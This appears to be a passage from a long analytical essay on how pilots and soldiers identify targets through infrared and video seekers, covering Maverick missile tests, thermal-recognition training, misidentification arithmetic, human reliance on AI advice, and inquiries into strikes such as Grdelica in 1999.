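The testers also told pilots to fly as if there were air defences but simulated none. Officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense doubted that aircraft flying these attack profiles would have had a very good chance of surviving, so pilots in the tests may have had more time to look than they would in combat. DOT&E's *Operational Test and Evaluation Report FY 1983*, the annual report of the Pentagon's testing office, lists more realistic simulations of enemy air defences among the needs of weapons testing in general.

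### Aids that added to the work

The F-16 had no aid that could point the Maverick's seeker at a target. Its navigation system guided the pilot to the right area, and the pilot then had to match the view outside to the infrared image on the screen. This is harder than matching the view to a television picture, because a dark green tank may look bright in infrared and a sunlit road may look even brighter.

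Aids on other aircraft caused their own problems. Pave Tack, an infrared targeting pod, was supposed to direct the crew to the target, but its switches were awkward and it did not work consistently with the missile's selectable views. GAO said the workarounds "created an excessive workload on the aircrew". On the F-4G, which hunted air-defence radars, the system that located the radars erased its directions whenever the crew pointed the missile by hand. The testers thought both faults could be corrected, but the Air Force had fixed neither by May 1983.

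Firing two missiles in one pass also added work. An F-16 pilot hit both targets this way, but the first launch disturbed the aircraft enough that he had to find the second target again. The testers judged that this exposed the aircraft for too long.

The Air Force was developing LANTIRN, a pair of pods that would let one pilot fly low at night, find a target and pass it to the Maverick automatically. In its February 1982 report, *The Air Force LANTIRN Program Must Surmount Some Formidable Difficulties*, GAO questioned whether a pilot could fly as low as the Air Force planned without an excessive workload. In the targeting pod's 1987 follow-on test, a second pilot sat in the back for safety. The test director's office in the Pentagon had objected that even a silent passenger would affect how the first pilot flew. GAO concluded that one person's ability to do the job had still not been demonstrated.

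### What the Air Force and Hughes answered

The Air Force answered the complaint that using the seeker was like looking through a drinking straw by saying that a pilot would seldom search with the seeker alone. Intelligence reports, controllers and other sensors would bring the aircraft to roughly the right place. A three-degree field of view also covers a good deal of ground from a distance, and the test pilot Nicolai recalled seeing columns of at least nine vehicles in the tests at Fort Riley, Kansas.

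Published estimates put the missile's standoff range against a tank at five to six miles. At five miles (eight kilometres), a 3-degree view is about 420 metres across, which is enough to find a column. If the picture had the 485 lines of the earlier examples, a vehicle 2.3 metres high would cover fewer than three of them. Switching to the 1.5-degree view would give about five lines. On Johnson's figures, the pilot would then have about a one-in-five chance of recognising the vehicle's class and a one-in-fifteen chance of identifying its type. So the pilot could probably find the column at that distance but would have to rely on somebody else to identify what was in it.

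Colonel Thomas Ferguson, who ran the programme, said that intelligence would report armoured vehicles in a certain place, and the pilot would fly there and look through the Maverick. If the targets were in the formations the pilot expected, "he can assume that's his target". Ferguson called it a critical assumption that there would be a great many targets. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was a misconception that a pilot would be searching unfamiliar country for a few vehicles. His assumptions were reasonable for a massed Soviet attack through West Germany, but a pilot relying on them could misidentify the target if the briefing is wrong or a friendly column is retreating down the same road.

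The Air Force and Hughes also pointed to the live firings. By the end of the 1982 tests, 20 of 26 missiles had hit, and only two of the six failures involved guidance. In 1985 Hughes announced 11 hits in 11 launches over seven days, against targets that included moving tanks and personnel carriers by day and night, and said the old criticism was out of date. The Los Angeles Times noted that the test programme included other launches and that its overall success rate was classified, so the 11 launches may have been a favourable run.

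These results rebut the complaint that the missile could not hold its lock. They are much weaker evidence of whether a pilot can find and judge a target, because a live firing on a range normally begins with an agreed target. The targets could also be unusually visible. In the follow-on tests at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, the Air Force used old M-47 tanks, which it estimated had a heat signature 200 degrees Celsius hotter than that of the M-60 tanks then in service.

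### The second round of tests

The follow-on tests ran from May 1984 to December 1985. At Volk Field, Wisconsin, the Air Force chose pilots who did not know the area and sent them against National Guard tank units trained in Soviet tactics. This addressed the most obvious complaint about the earlier tests but left several others.

GAO found that the pilots were among the Air Force's most proficient and had long experience with the infrared Maverick. Their briefings gave the moving column's position to within a few kilometres, although it was supposed to be 60 kilometres behind the front. The target area was flat, clear and easy to tell from its surroundings, and the initial point was a prominent rock outcrop. On half the sorties, burning oil drums added some clutter after the second pass. The pilots sometimes heard a warning after a certain time, but they could ignore it and keep trying to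 lock. They did not have to dodge even when told that air defences had found them.

The Air Force said it could not simulate mobile air defences because no suitable equipment existed, but GAO found that such equipment did exist. Pentagon testing officials then told GAO that using it would have cost too much and delayed the test.

The choice of vehicles also made success easier. Of the 17 in the target group, 14 were armoured, so a pilot who locked onto one at random would have picked an armoured vehicle 82 per cent of the time. Air Force intelligence officials said that pilots could just as easily encounter groups with more trucks than tanks. GAO also mentions briefly that the test did not require pilots to interpret infrared images, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence on how well they can do so.

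Several Pentagon offices objected to the use of hit rates as the measure of success. They wanted to multiply the chances of seven steps:

1. locating the target area
2. finding the group of targets
3. keeping the lock
4. having locked onto a vehicle
5. having locked onto an armoured vehicle
6. launching and hitting
7. destroying the target

If each step had a 90 per cent chance of success, all seven would succeed only 48 per cent of the time. The public report omits the real figures. The chance that all seven steps succeed is a much better measure than the hit rate, and it counts hitting a truck instead of a tank as a failure, but it would still count hitting a friendly tank as a success. The Air Force won the argument in practice, since the missile went into full production in March 1986.

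### What pilots say they relied on

Anderegg's chapter on the missile, "Maverick: Love It or Hate It", describes an early test in 1970 in which a crew made several passes before the pilot could see their target, a small armoured personnel carrier. By then they were so low on fuel that they had to return without firing the missile. The seeker could track a building from several miles away, but a tank at five miles was too small. Small vehicles were also hard to see with the naked eye from a jet flying at 500 miles an hour. Anderegg called the B model, which doubled the magnification, "an improvement, but not much of one".

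In 1972 F-4 crews used the television-guided Maverick missile in combat in South-East Asia. One of the first missiles destroyed a truck, and the crew's commander reprimanded them for spending a $25,000 missile on a $500 vehicle. The next day the general in charge restricted Mavericks to tracked vehicles and storage caves. This made identification harder, because crews now had to tell a tracked vehicle from a truck. Another crew locked onto a large leafy bush that they took for an enemy tank, and destroyed it.

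These crews had video recorders, so they could see after landing where they had gone wrong. They found, for example, that the tracker could slip onto a shadow almost unnoticed. Crews can easily miss a mistake in flight that is obvious when they replay the tape.

Nicolai was confident that most attack pilots knew enough about tanks to tell Soviet armour from friendly armour through the infrared seeker. He said he would not fire until he had made sure, as best he could, that the target was an enemy. His view deserves some weight because he flew many of the tests, but he was defending a missile whose funding was in doubt.

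Some conditions make targets much easier to identify. Smithsonian Magazine's *Day We Killed 23 Tanks*, a pilot's memoir of the 1991 Gulf War, describes two A-10s reaching an Iraqi tank convoy at sunrise on 25 February. The hot engines glowed against the cool sand, and each set of tracks that left the road ended at a tank. A night flight had already spotted the column, so the pilots did not have to identify it from the picture alone.

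Eight years later, pilots over Kosovo had to search broken country for scattered vehicles among civilians, a task that Colonel Ferguson had called a misconception. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) revisits strikes he made there in an A-10. On 8 April 1999 a radar aircraft reported a convoy of 50 vehicles, but when Haun reached it, he saw a column of refugees. He then received a drone report of a tank and two armoured personnel carriers nearby. He saw them from the cockpit, flew north to set up an attack and looked again through the seeker of an infrared Maverick. In the video he identified the largest vehicle as a self-propelled gun, which looks much like a tank, and destroyed it. In 2010 he went back, and two brothers from the village confirmed that it had been a tracked artillery piece.

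Haun had checked the target three times, using the drone's report, his own eyes and the seeker, and he had time to leave and come back. He normally stayed above 10,000 feet, or three kilometres, to avoid guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Flying higher gave pilots more time but made targets harder to see in detail. With a 1.5-degree view and 485 lines, a pilot has an even chance of identifying a target at about 3.3 kilometres, so even a target directly below Haun was close to that distance. The F-16 pilots whom McDaniels describes had to stay above 15,000 feet early in the campaign, where the same picture would have given them less than an even chance. Commanders later lowered the minimum altitude to 5,000 feet because finding and identifying targets was so difficult.

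A-10 pilots over Kosovo also carried stabilised binoculars with 20-times magnification. The U.S. Air Force's *Pilots work to eliminate collateral damage* quotes an A-10 pilot who had used binoculars the day before to make sure that a target was an enemy, although he also had a targeting pod and television Mavericks.

Haun visited six of his strike sites in 2010. Witnesses on the ground confirmed what he had reported where he had seen the target itself. The exception was a strike on 12 May 1999, when he found a metal building about 60 metres long, with mud tracks leading to it from freshly dug earth banks like those that Serbian tanks used. A drone had watched military vehicles go into another large building the day before. He inferred that the metal building held armour too, but witnesses did not confirm this. A sharper seeker would hardly have helped, because the metal walls hid whatever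 was inside.

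## Why do people misidentify vehicles they can see clearly?

In the 1990s the US Army had soldiers identify armoured vehicles from thermal images on a computer screen. Nothing blocked the view, some of the images were taken at close range, and in one exercise the soldiers had unlimited time. They still confused the front of the American M1 tank with that of the Soviet T-72, as Dyer and O'Kane report in *CVIPLUS*.

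Thresholds such as N50 describe how much detail a person needs to have an even chance of identifying a vehicle. Identification is unlikely with less detail, but even plenty of detail isn't enough if the observer doesn't know which details matter and what they mean.

A recent experiment with aircraft separates these two requirements quite well. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked people to sort aircraft into friendly and enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. In the practice trials nothing hid the aircraft and nobody had to hurry. Even so, 702 young adults with some university education were right only 52 per cent of the time, about what they would have scored by guessing. A group of 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's officer academy, scored 77 per cent. (Some members of the public may simply not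 have tried very hard, as people often don't in surveys.)

### What a thermal camera shows

An ordinary camera records the light a vehicle reflects, so its picture shows paint, shadows and markings. A thermal imager records the infrared radiation the vehicle gives off, which depends mainly on how hot each surface is. Patches of ordinary paint at the same temperature look almost alike in a thermal image, whatever their colours, so a flag or number on the side of a truck usually disappears.

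In a thermal image, the parts of a vehicle that stand out are the engine, the exhaust and the parts that rub together, such as the tracks and wheels. A soldier who knows a tank from photographs therefore also has to learn how it looks in a thermal image. *Strategy for combat vehicle thermal recognition training* (O'Kane and O'Connor, 1998) describes Army software that teaches soldiers the shapes and positions of these heat sources, mainly engines.

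A vehicle's thermal appearance also changes. A tank that has just driven ten kilometres has hot road wheels, while one that has been parked in a wood all night may have no hot parts. Metal and soil warm and cool at different rates, so a hull that is brighter than the ground in the afternoon can be darker than the ground before dawn, and at some point in between they look equally bright. According to Dyer and O'Kane, sunshine tends to make the shape of the turret clearer and parts of the suspension look cooler.

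In one experiment, soldiers learned to identify six vehicles from thermal pictures taken at night, in which hot parts were white. They then took a test in which hot parts were black, a setting that many thermal sights offer. They correctly named 88 per cent of the vehicles in night pictures but 79 per cent in day pictures, where the sun had also changed the pattern of heat.

Even the night pictures showed vehicles under favourable conditions. The crews had driven them for 20 minutes beforehand and left the engines idling, and the Army took the pictures in April and August. The experiments therefore do not show how well the soldiers would have recognised a cold tank in January.

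### Why mistakes fall on lookalikes

People tend to mistake a vehicle for one that shares its visible parts. O'Kane, Biederman and colleagues (1997), in *An Account of Object Identification Confusions*, tested this with trained military observers and thermal pictures that varied in distance, noise and viewing angle. They first arranged the vehicles in a branching tree, placing vehicles closer together the fewer differences an observer could detect in their parts.

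The distance between two vehicles on the tree strongly predicted how often observers confused them, although O'Kane and colleagues had built the tree without knowing the error rates. Blur or noise can make two vehicles look more alike by hiding the parts that distinguish them. The viewing angle can do the same even in a sharp picture. From the front, most of a tank's distinctive parts are out of sight, leaving a wide box with a smaller box on top.

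In their third experiment, Dyer and O'Kane trained 67 infantry soldiers on three pairs of vehicles, each with an American vehicle and a Soviet-designed one of the same kind. The pairs were the M1 and T-72 tanks, the tracked M2 and BMP-2 troop carriers, and the wheeled LAV-25 and BTR-80. In the first exercise after group instruction, the soldiers correctly named 83 per cent of the side views but only 60 per cent of the front and rear views. Scores for individual vehicles seen from the front or rear ranged from 27 to 83 per cent.

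Observers confused the T-72 with the M1, the LAV with the BTR, and the BMP with both the T-72 and the M2. Most of these errors involve mistaking an American vehicle for a Soviet-designed one or the reverse, so they could lead a gunner to fire on a friendly vehicle or spare an enemy one.

All these pictures came from a camera on the ground. A pilot looking down also sees the roof and the engine deck, which might make some of the pairs easier to tell apart, but the experiments did not test that.

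How well people identify a vehicle also depends on which other vehicles it could be. In the first experiment, 24 soldiers learned eight vehicles in groups of two or three, and had to get at least 79 per cent right for a pair or 85 per cent for a group of three. When all eight appeared together, the average score was 78 per cent for the M1 but 44 per cent for the ZSU-23-4, a Soviet anti-aircraft gun on tracks. The soldiers had learned to tell each vehicle from the others in its group, which didn't prepare them to tell it from the rest. A pilot who can reliably tell a tank from a truck may likewise not know how a tracked excavator looks in infrared.

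### The same vehicle a few hundred metres closer

In the summer of 1990, six NATO countries held a field trial called BEST TWO at Mourmelon in France. Tanks, armoured personnel carriers and trucks drove towards a thermal camera from four kilometres away, stopping roughly every 300 metres. Dutch researchers later showed five-second clips of the stops to students and conscripts, who had to identify each vehicle as one of six types. The observers knew where in the picture to look, and before the test they had scored at least 95 per cent on close-ups. The researchers dropped the weakest of them, leaving eleven in the main experiment.

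Identification depends on more than the amount of detail in the picture. Scores rose steadily for some vehicles as they came closer. But on one of the two approach routes, observers easily identified one vehicle at 3,900 metres and again at 2,400, and found it extremely difficult to identify at 3,600, between 3,000 and 2,600, and at 2,000. The picture had almost twice as many lines on the vehicle at 2,000 metres as at 3,900.

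The ground behind the vehicle explains the difference. The vehicle stood out clearly at some stops, but at others it was barely visible or looked like one of the other vehicles. On a second route, at most 200 metres from the first, observers correctly identified the same vehicle at nearly every distance out to 3,500 metres.

On average, people recognised vehicles from 1.8 times as far away as a model based on Johnson's method predicted, so the laboratory thresholds were too pessimistic for that clear, dry weather. In individual runs, the range varied from 0.9 to 3.6 times the prediction. A pilot used to recognising tanks at three kilometres could still fail at two because of a warm patch of track behind the tank.

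Camouflage can have a similar effect. Three of the vehicles were also shown with nets that covered their hot spots but left their shapes much the same. The nets made little difference for two of them, probably because few hot parts were visible from the front. Observers usually recognised the third from up to 3,500 metres without the net but only about 2,000 metres with it, and beyond that they often mistook it for one particular other vehicle. When the missing detail is the one that distinguishes two similar vehicles, the target may look just like the other vehicle, and the observer has no reason to feel unsure.

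### What training changes

The Army fielded its first thermal sights for anti-tank missiles in the 1970s without any material to teach soldiers how to recognise targets through them. Dyer and O'Kane attribute night-time friendly-fire incidents in the 1991 Gulf War partly to this lack of training.

The training programme worked well for the vehicles it covered. Over three experiments with a total of 126 soldiers, average scores on thermal pictures rose by 34 percentage points for those vehicles and by 6 for the others. The soldiers took the same test before and after training, so some might have remembered the pictures. But both tests also included the untrained vehicles, and the small gain on those suggests that memory of the test explains little of the improvement.

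O'Kane and O'Connor also report that training worked in an experiment with 109 soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas. Feedback seems to matter a good deal. In Dyer and O'Kane's second experiment, soldiers who could compare the vehicle on the screen with the one they had wrongly named went on to score 88 per cent on new kinds of picture, compared with 79 per cent for those told only whether they were right.

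Training also cut the average time soldiers took to name a vehicle in a thermal picture, from 15 seconds to 7.7 in the second and third experiments. These were pictures at the closest range, and the soldiers were sitting at a desk and had not been told to hurry. The pilot closing on a tank in the earlier example had perhaps four seconds to look at the screen.

Soldiers still confused some vehicles after training. When those who had practised on pictures of near vehicles took a test with distant ones, they scored above 80 per cent only for the M1 and the M2, and 53 per cent for the BMP. The American vehicles had more distinctive heat patterns. Nearly everyone improved with training, but soldiers who started near the bottom tended to stay there.

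All 14 vehicles in the programme were military. Soldiers learned to choose among tanks, troop carriers, army trucks and similar vehicles, and every answer in the tests was one of those names. They did not practise recognising a warm shape on a road as a civilian vehicle, such as a bus.

### How earlier impressions shape later ones

The Dutch researchers showed observers the BEST TWO clips either in random order of distance or as an approach from four kilometres inwards, as a pilot or gunner would see it. At the stops where the ground made a vehicle hard to identify, scores dropped sharply in the random order but stayed much steadier during an approach, because observers usually kept their earlier answer.

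Keeping an earlier identification is sensible when the earlier view was better. But observers can be just as consistent about a wrong answer, so an early mistake could survive several pictures too poor to confirm or contradict it. The steadier scores suggest that a pilot who forms a first impression through the canopy will tend to keep it unless the seeker's video clearly contradicts it.

The observers also said whether they were sure of the exact type, sure only of the class, or sure of neither. About 80 per cent of their first confident identifications were correct, as were 75 per cent of their first confident recognitions. These percentages hardly changed with distance, which suggests that each observer answered on reaching a certain level of confidence. A gunner ordered to fire on identifying the target would act on that first identification, which was wrong about one time in five.

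People varied widely in how confident they had to be before giving an answer. The share of first recognitions that were correct ranged from 55 per cent for one observer to 97 per cent for another, and was not significantly related to how well they did when they had to answer every time. Civilians averaged 82 per cent and soldiers 69 per cent. In the ship experiment, too, one man gave answers much more readily than the rest.

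Observers who know that targets are present may also report targets that aren't there. In a short test at Mourmelon, observers used thermal imagers to search for an attack force that had taken cover along a ridge two kilometres away. They found only about half of the vehicles, and half of their reports were false alarms. The organisers ran this test only once, so the numbers are rough.

Another part of the trial bears on the Air Force's argument, made for the infrared Maverick, that a pilot can recognise a column by its formation. Observers watched columns of eight or twelve vehicles and had to say how long each column was and where its tanks were. They judged the vehicles one at a time as each came into view, often through the leading vehicle's dust. They never took in a column as a whole, which the researchers had thought they might.

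### Advice from a colleague or a machine

An observer may also hear another opinion before deciding. After practice trials, Kahn and colleagues asked each participant to classify ten aircraft, some of whose features were partly or fully hidden. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. After most answers, they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. They were told that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested. By design, the advice was as likely to be wrong as right, however the adviser was described.

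The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public, with rates of 14 and 23 per cent in a summary table. At least in this task, it made little difference whether the advice came from a person or a machine. Cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of trials with the AI and 6.1 per cent with the analyst, and the public in 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. These rates, from the comparison between advisers, are about half those in the summary table.

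The description of the adviser affected only the cadets, who switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had supposedly been through extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it had not. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which is a fair reading of the cadets' attitude, since testing ought to matter. In this experiment, though, the cadets were relying on a description that had no connection with whether the advice was right.

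In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, members of the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials. The number of trials suggests that this is a share of all trials with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of those. If so, they followed the AI in about 18 per cent of the trials in which it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to this error and that military education may be part of the reason. At least some of the difference has a simpler explanation. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, and someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice. The public also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time most people had seen more of AI's mistakes.

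Rejecting good advice can be just as harmful. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after dismissing correct information from their combat system.

In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, Kogler (2003) tested an aid for infantry rifles that was supposed to tell friend from foe. The number of friendly targets that participants engaged depended on how clearly they could see and how reliable the aid was, and each factor changed the effect of the other. Neither factor significantly affected how many enemy targets they missed, but the experiment apparently had only twelve participants and could easily have failed to detect a modest effect.

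A more accurate aid does not necessarily make people better at catching its mistakes. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more over-reliance errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has repeatedly seen an aid succeed has little reason to check it the next time.

The kind of mistake an aid makes matters as well as the number. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), an experiment in which military operators searched for undersea threats with an imperfect aid, lists this as a limitation of its design. An aid that raises false alarms at random soon looks unreliable, but one that is nearly always right except that it mistakes every tractor for an armoured vehicle may seem excellent until a tractor appears. The experiment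 also tested operators who had been awake for about 24 hours, but only with the aid, so it can't show directly whether tired people would do better without one.

### When most of the vehicles are harmless

Suppose a pilot calls 90 per cent of hostile vehicles hostile and 90 per cent of harmless vehicles harmless. The share of the pilot's "hostile" calls that are correct depends on how many of the vehicles are hostile, so it is not necessarily 90 per cent.

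If a pilot correctly identifies 90 per cent of hostile vehicles and 90 per cent of harmless ones, the share of "hostile" calls that are wrong depends on how many of the vehicles are harmless. Among 1,000 vehicles on the roads around a town, of which 900 are harmless, the pilot calls 90 of the 100 hostile vehicles hostile, but also 90 of the harmless ones, so half of the 180 "hostile" calls are wrong. Among 1,000 vehicles in an armoured advance, of which only 50 are harmless, the pilot calls 855 of the 950 hostile vehicles hostile, along with 5 of the harmless ones, so only 5 of the 860 "hostile" calls are wrong, or about 0.6 per cent.

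In general, let $h$ be the share of vehicles that are hostile, $a$ the share of hostile vehicles that the pilot calls hostile, and $b$ the share of harmless vehicles that the pilot calls harmless. The share of "hostile" calls that are wrong is

$$W = \frac{(1-b)(1-h)}{a\,h + (1-b)(1-h)}$$

When nine in ten vehicles are harmless, a pilot must correctly classify 99.5 per cent of the harmless ones to get $W$ down to 5 per cent without missing more hostile vehicles. None of the experiments in this or earlier sections produced scores that high, and hardly any included harmless vehicles.

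An overall accuracy figure can also hide which way a pilot tends to err. Here are two pilots who each score 87.5 per cent on a test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless vehicles:

| Pilot | Hostile vehicles called hostile | Harmless vehicles called harmless | Wrong "hostile" calls when 90% are harmless | Wrong "hostile" calls when 5% are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 95% | 80% | 65% | 1.1% |
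| Cautious | 77% | 98% | 19% | 0.1% |

A commander therefore can't judge how reliable a lock is from a single accuracy figure. That judgment requires both error rates and a reasonable idea of what else is on the road.

The same arithmetic limits what the follow-on Maverick tests in Wisconsin could show, because 14 of the 17 vehicles in the target group were armoured. If a pilot correctly identified 90 per cent of each kind and locked onto every vehicle that looked armoured, about 2 per cent of the lock-ons would be on unarmoured vehicles. If the group had contained 3 armoured vehicles and 14 trucks, the same pilot's share would have been about a third.

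A pilot can reasonably use a briefing to judge how likely a vehicle is to be hostile before looking at it. If the pilot identifies both hostile and harmless vehicles correctly 90 per cent of the time, seeing a vehicle that looks hostile multiplies the odds that it is hostile by nine, and seeing one that looks harmless divides them by nine. Suppose a pilot is told that 19 out of 20 vehicles on a road are hostile. If a vehicle then looks harmless, the odds that it is hostile fall from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1, so a pilot who reasons perfectly from the briefing would still attack. If the briefing is wrong and the road is full of refugees, the seeker video isn't strong enough evidence to prevent an attack on them.

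A second check helps most when it can fail in different ways from the first. If nine in ten vehicles are harmless, a second independent look that also suggests "hostile" cuts the chance that the call is wrong from 50 per cent to 10. But a second person who has already heard "tank" is not independent, and neither is a second look at the same front view against the same warm ground. Haun's three checks in Kosovo, by drone, by eye and through the seeker, were at least of different kinds, which made them much more useful than three people looking at one screen.

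## What went wrong in strikes directed by video?

An operator can hit the wrong thing because the picture has too little detail or leaves out the surroundings, because there is no time to act on it, or because the operator already has a mistaken belief that the picture doesn't correct. Experimenters can vary these causes one at a time, but they tend to occur together in real strikes. The best evidence about them in real strikes comes from official inquiries into those that killed civilians.

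Four strikes are especially useful here:

| Strike | What the people directing it looked through | How long they watched before attacking | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grdelica railway bridge, Serbia, April 1999 | Video from the weapon's own nose | Train in view for seconds | At least 10 |
| Djakovica convoy, Kosovo, April 1999 | Mainly the naked eye, from a jet | Minutes | About 70 to 75 |
| Uruzgan convoy, Afghanistan, February 2010 | Surveillance video from a drone | Hours | Up to 23 |
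| Kabul car, Afghanistan, August 2021 | Surveillance video from a drone | About eight hours | 10 |

Grdelica was the only one of these strikes in which the weapon's own seeker supplied the picture. The laser-guided bombs at Djakovica and the Hellfire missile at Kabul also had seekers, but these homed on reflected laser light. The people watching in the two Afghan cases had far more time than in the Grdelica strike, so lack of time cannot explain most of their mistakes.

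Maverick missiles have also hit friendly vehicles. On 29 January 1991, one fired by an American A-10 destroyed a US Marine armoured vehicle near the Saudi town of Khafji and killed seven Marines. Four weeks later, A-10s fired Mavericks at two British Warrior troop carriers in southern Iraq and killed nine soldiers.

### The weapon at Grdelica

At about 11.40 am on 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A five-carriage passenger train from Belgrade was crossing, and both of the aircraft's weapons hit the train.

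The number of dead is uncertain. Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in NATO Air Campaign* (2000) gives 20. The Serbian Ministry of Defence's *Twenty Years of Rocketing the Train in Grdelica* gives 15 identified victims and an assumed total of more than 50.

A committee conducted the main inquiry to advise the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, on whether to investigate NATO for war crimes. The committee worked only from documents, relying heavily on NATO's press statements and on two studies by a German critic, Ekkehard Wenz. NATO took three months to answer the committee's questions, and then sent a general reply.

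The committee described the weapons as laser-guided, but it also quoted the US deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, who called them electro-optically guided, meaning they steered by a picture. Hamre was probably right, because Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) cites a New York Times report that the aircraft was an F-15E firing the AGM-130, a rocket-powered version of the GBU-15 glide bomb.

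*AGM-130 Improved Modular Infrared Sensor (IMIRS) Flight Test*, by Corej and Kosan, describes how crews used this weapon with a new infrared seeker in the mid-1990s. Clark's account of the Grdelica strike did not specify which seeker the weapons carried. The F-15E has a second crew member, the weapon systems officer, who watches the seeker's video over a radio link and steers the weapon. On the practice runs, the officer started searching about 27 kilometres from the target, with a field of view of 3 to 6 degrees, and the final phase began at 7.4 kilometres. After locking on, the officer could adjust the aim point slightly without breaking the lock.

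The testers scored detection when the officer could see the target area, recognition when he could pick out the right building from a group, and identification when he could see the exact point to hit. These criteria suit an attack on a bunker, but they all concern a place, so an officer could meet the standard for identifying a bridge without noticing a train on it.

The same officers also recognised and identified a target from further away on later runs, so some of their success came from knowing the place. Knowing the place would also have helped an operator identify the bridge, but not a train.

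### Why the train appeared so late

The day after the strike, General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, showed the video at a press conference. He said the pilot had launched the weapon from many miles away and never saw the bridge with his own eyes. The pilot was concentrating on his aim point, on a screen about five inches across, when the train came into view "with less than a second to go". Clark said the weapon was locked by then and the pilot could not divert it.

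A senior air commander gave a slightly different explanation later that day, according to The Independent's *War in the Balkans* coverage. He suggested that other distractions in the cockpit might have drawn the pilot's eye from the screen. A lighter workload would help an operator who missed a train at the edge of the picture because they were looking away, but not one who missed it because they were staring at the crosshairs.

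Geometry explains much of why the train appeared so late, whatever the operator was looking at. Corej and Kosan describe one live firing, with a planned launch speed of 480 knots, or about 250 metres a second. If the weapon at Grdelica flew at that speed with a 6-degree view centred on the bridge, the picture would have reached about 390 metres to either side 30 seconds before impact. A train travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and due to arrive with the weapon would have been 830 metres away. Like the bus in the earlier example, the train would have stayed outside the shrinking frame until it was almost at the aim point. This is the soda-straw problem in a real strike, though the figures are rough because the track may have crossed the view at a slant and the operator may have used another setting.

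A sharper seeker with the same field of view would not have given earlier warning. Amnesty International argued that the attacking aircraft or another one could have flown over first to check for trains. That would have covered the area outside the seeker's view, at some risk to the crew.

### One second or seven?

In January 2000, Arnd Festerling of the German newspaper Frankfurter Rundschau cast doubt on Clark's "less than a second" by reporting that NATO had shown the video much too fast. The World Socialist Web Site (2000), which strongly opposed the war, relays his calculation. On the tape, the train is clearly visible for 2.3 seconds before impact, which implies that it was moving at 300 kilometres an hour. Festerling thought even 100 was probably too fast for a Serbian train of the time. If the real speed was 100, the tape was running at three times normal speed and the operator had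 6.9 seconds.

The train covers about 190 metres of track between coming into view and the impact, however fast anyone plays the tape. Each proposed playback speed therefore implies a speed for the train:

| Playback speed | Real speed of the train | Real time in view |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 300 km/h | 2.3 seconds |
| 1.5 times normal | 200 km/h | 3.5 seconds |
| Twice normal | 150 km/h | 4.6 seconds |
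| Three times normal | 100 km/h | 6.9 seconds |

A Pentagon spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Vic Warzinski, confirmed that the tape ran at three times normal speed. Clark told Democracy Now! in 2004 that he had not known the tape was accelerated and thought the factor was one and a half, which would require a remarkably fast train. Even at the speed NATO showed, the train was visible for more than two seconds, so "less than a second" does not describe how long it was on the screen. The phrase may describe when the operator noticed the train, since Clark had talked to the team at the air base.

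NATO blamed the error on haste. According to a wire story that a mailing list reposted as *he who controls the present* (2000), analysts in Italy routinely compressed such videos to twice normal speed to get through them quickly. Somebody then sent the file to NATO's military headquarters in Belgium without restoring the original speed. The timing data was lost in the transfer, and software that dropped similar frames made the picture jerkier. Staff rushing to prepare for the press conference did not notice the error.

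This is a plausible explanation of how the mistake happened, but it does not explain why NATO, which found the error in October 1999, left the fast version on its website and made no announcement. CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?* quotes Pentagon spokesman P. J. Crowley as saying the crew could not have diverted the missile before the train came into view. That is true at any playback speed, but the dispute was over what the crew could have done after the train appeared.

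In the ship experiment at China Lake, aircrew needed about four seconds to look at a new image, even though they were waiting for it. If the officer at Grdelica also took four seconds to notice the train, understand what it was and decide what to do, he had only three of his seven seconds left to steer.

The AGM-130 carried a 2,000-pound bomb, so a near miss could still have killed passengers. To move the point of impact by a distance $d$ in time $t$, a weapon needs a steady sideways acceleration of

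$$a = \frac{2d}{t^2}$$

Moving the weapon's impact point 200 metres takes about 0.8 g (1 g is the acceleration of gravity) over seven seconds, 4.5 g over three and 41 g over one. An operator who reacted at once with seven seconds left might have steered clear, if the weapon could turn that sharply and the radio link held, but with one second left it was too late to avoid the train. Corej and Kosan report that the command link dropped out more often as the controlling aircraft moved further away, and that on one test run the dropouts might have prevented an accurate delivery.

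The corrected tape badly weakens Clark's explanation, but it does not show that a competent operator would have avoided hitting the train. The committee took much the same view. It concluded that even on Wenz's estimate, the person controlling the bomb probably had "less than 7 or 8 seconds", while in a fast aircraft and doing several other things. It thought it irrelevant whether that person was the pilot, as Clark had said, or the weapons officer. The committee seems to have dismissed this distinction too quickly, because a weapons officer in the back seat does not have to fly. If Wenz was right about the aircraft, the operator's workload was lighter than Clark's account suggested.

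Wenz also believed that the officer had aimed at the train on purpose. The committee examined the frames and disagreed. The crosshairs were on the bridge before the train appeared and stayed there, apart from a drop of a couple of feet in the last few seconds.

### Why there was a second weapon

After the first impact, the crew knew they had hit a train and that the bridge was still standing. Clark said the pilot believed he still had to accomplish his mission, so he circled back and aimed at the end of the bridge opposite the side the train had come from. Smoke and cloud covered the bridge as the weapon approached. The train had meanwhile slid forward, and the weapon hit part of it. The senior commander quoted by The Independent thought the crew's orders would have called for two attacks anyway.

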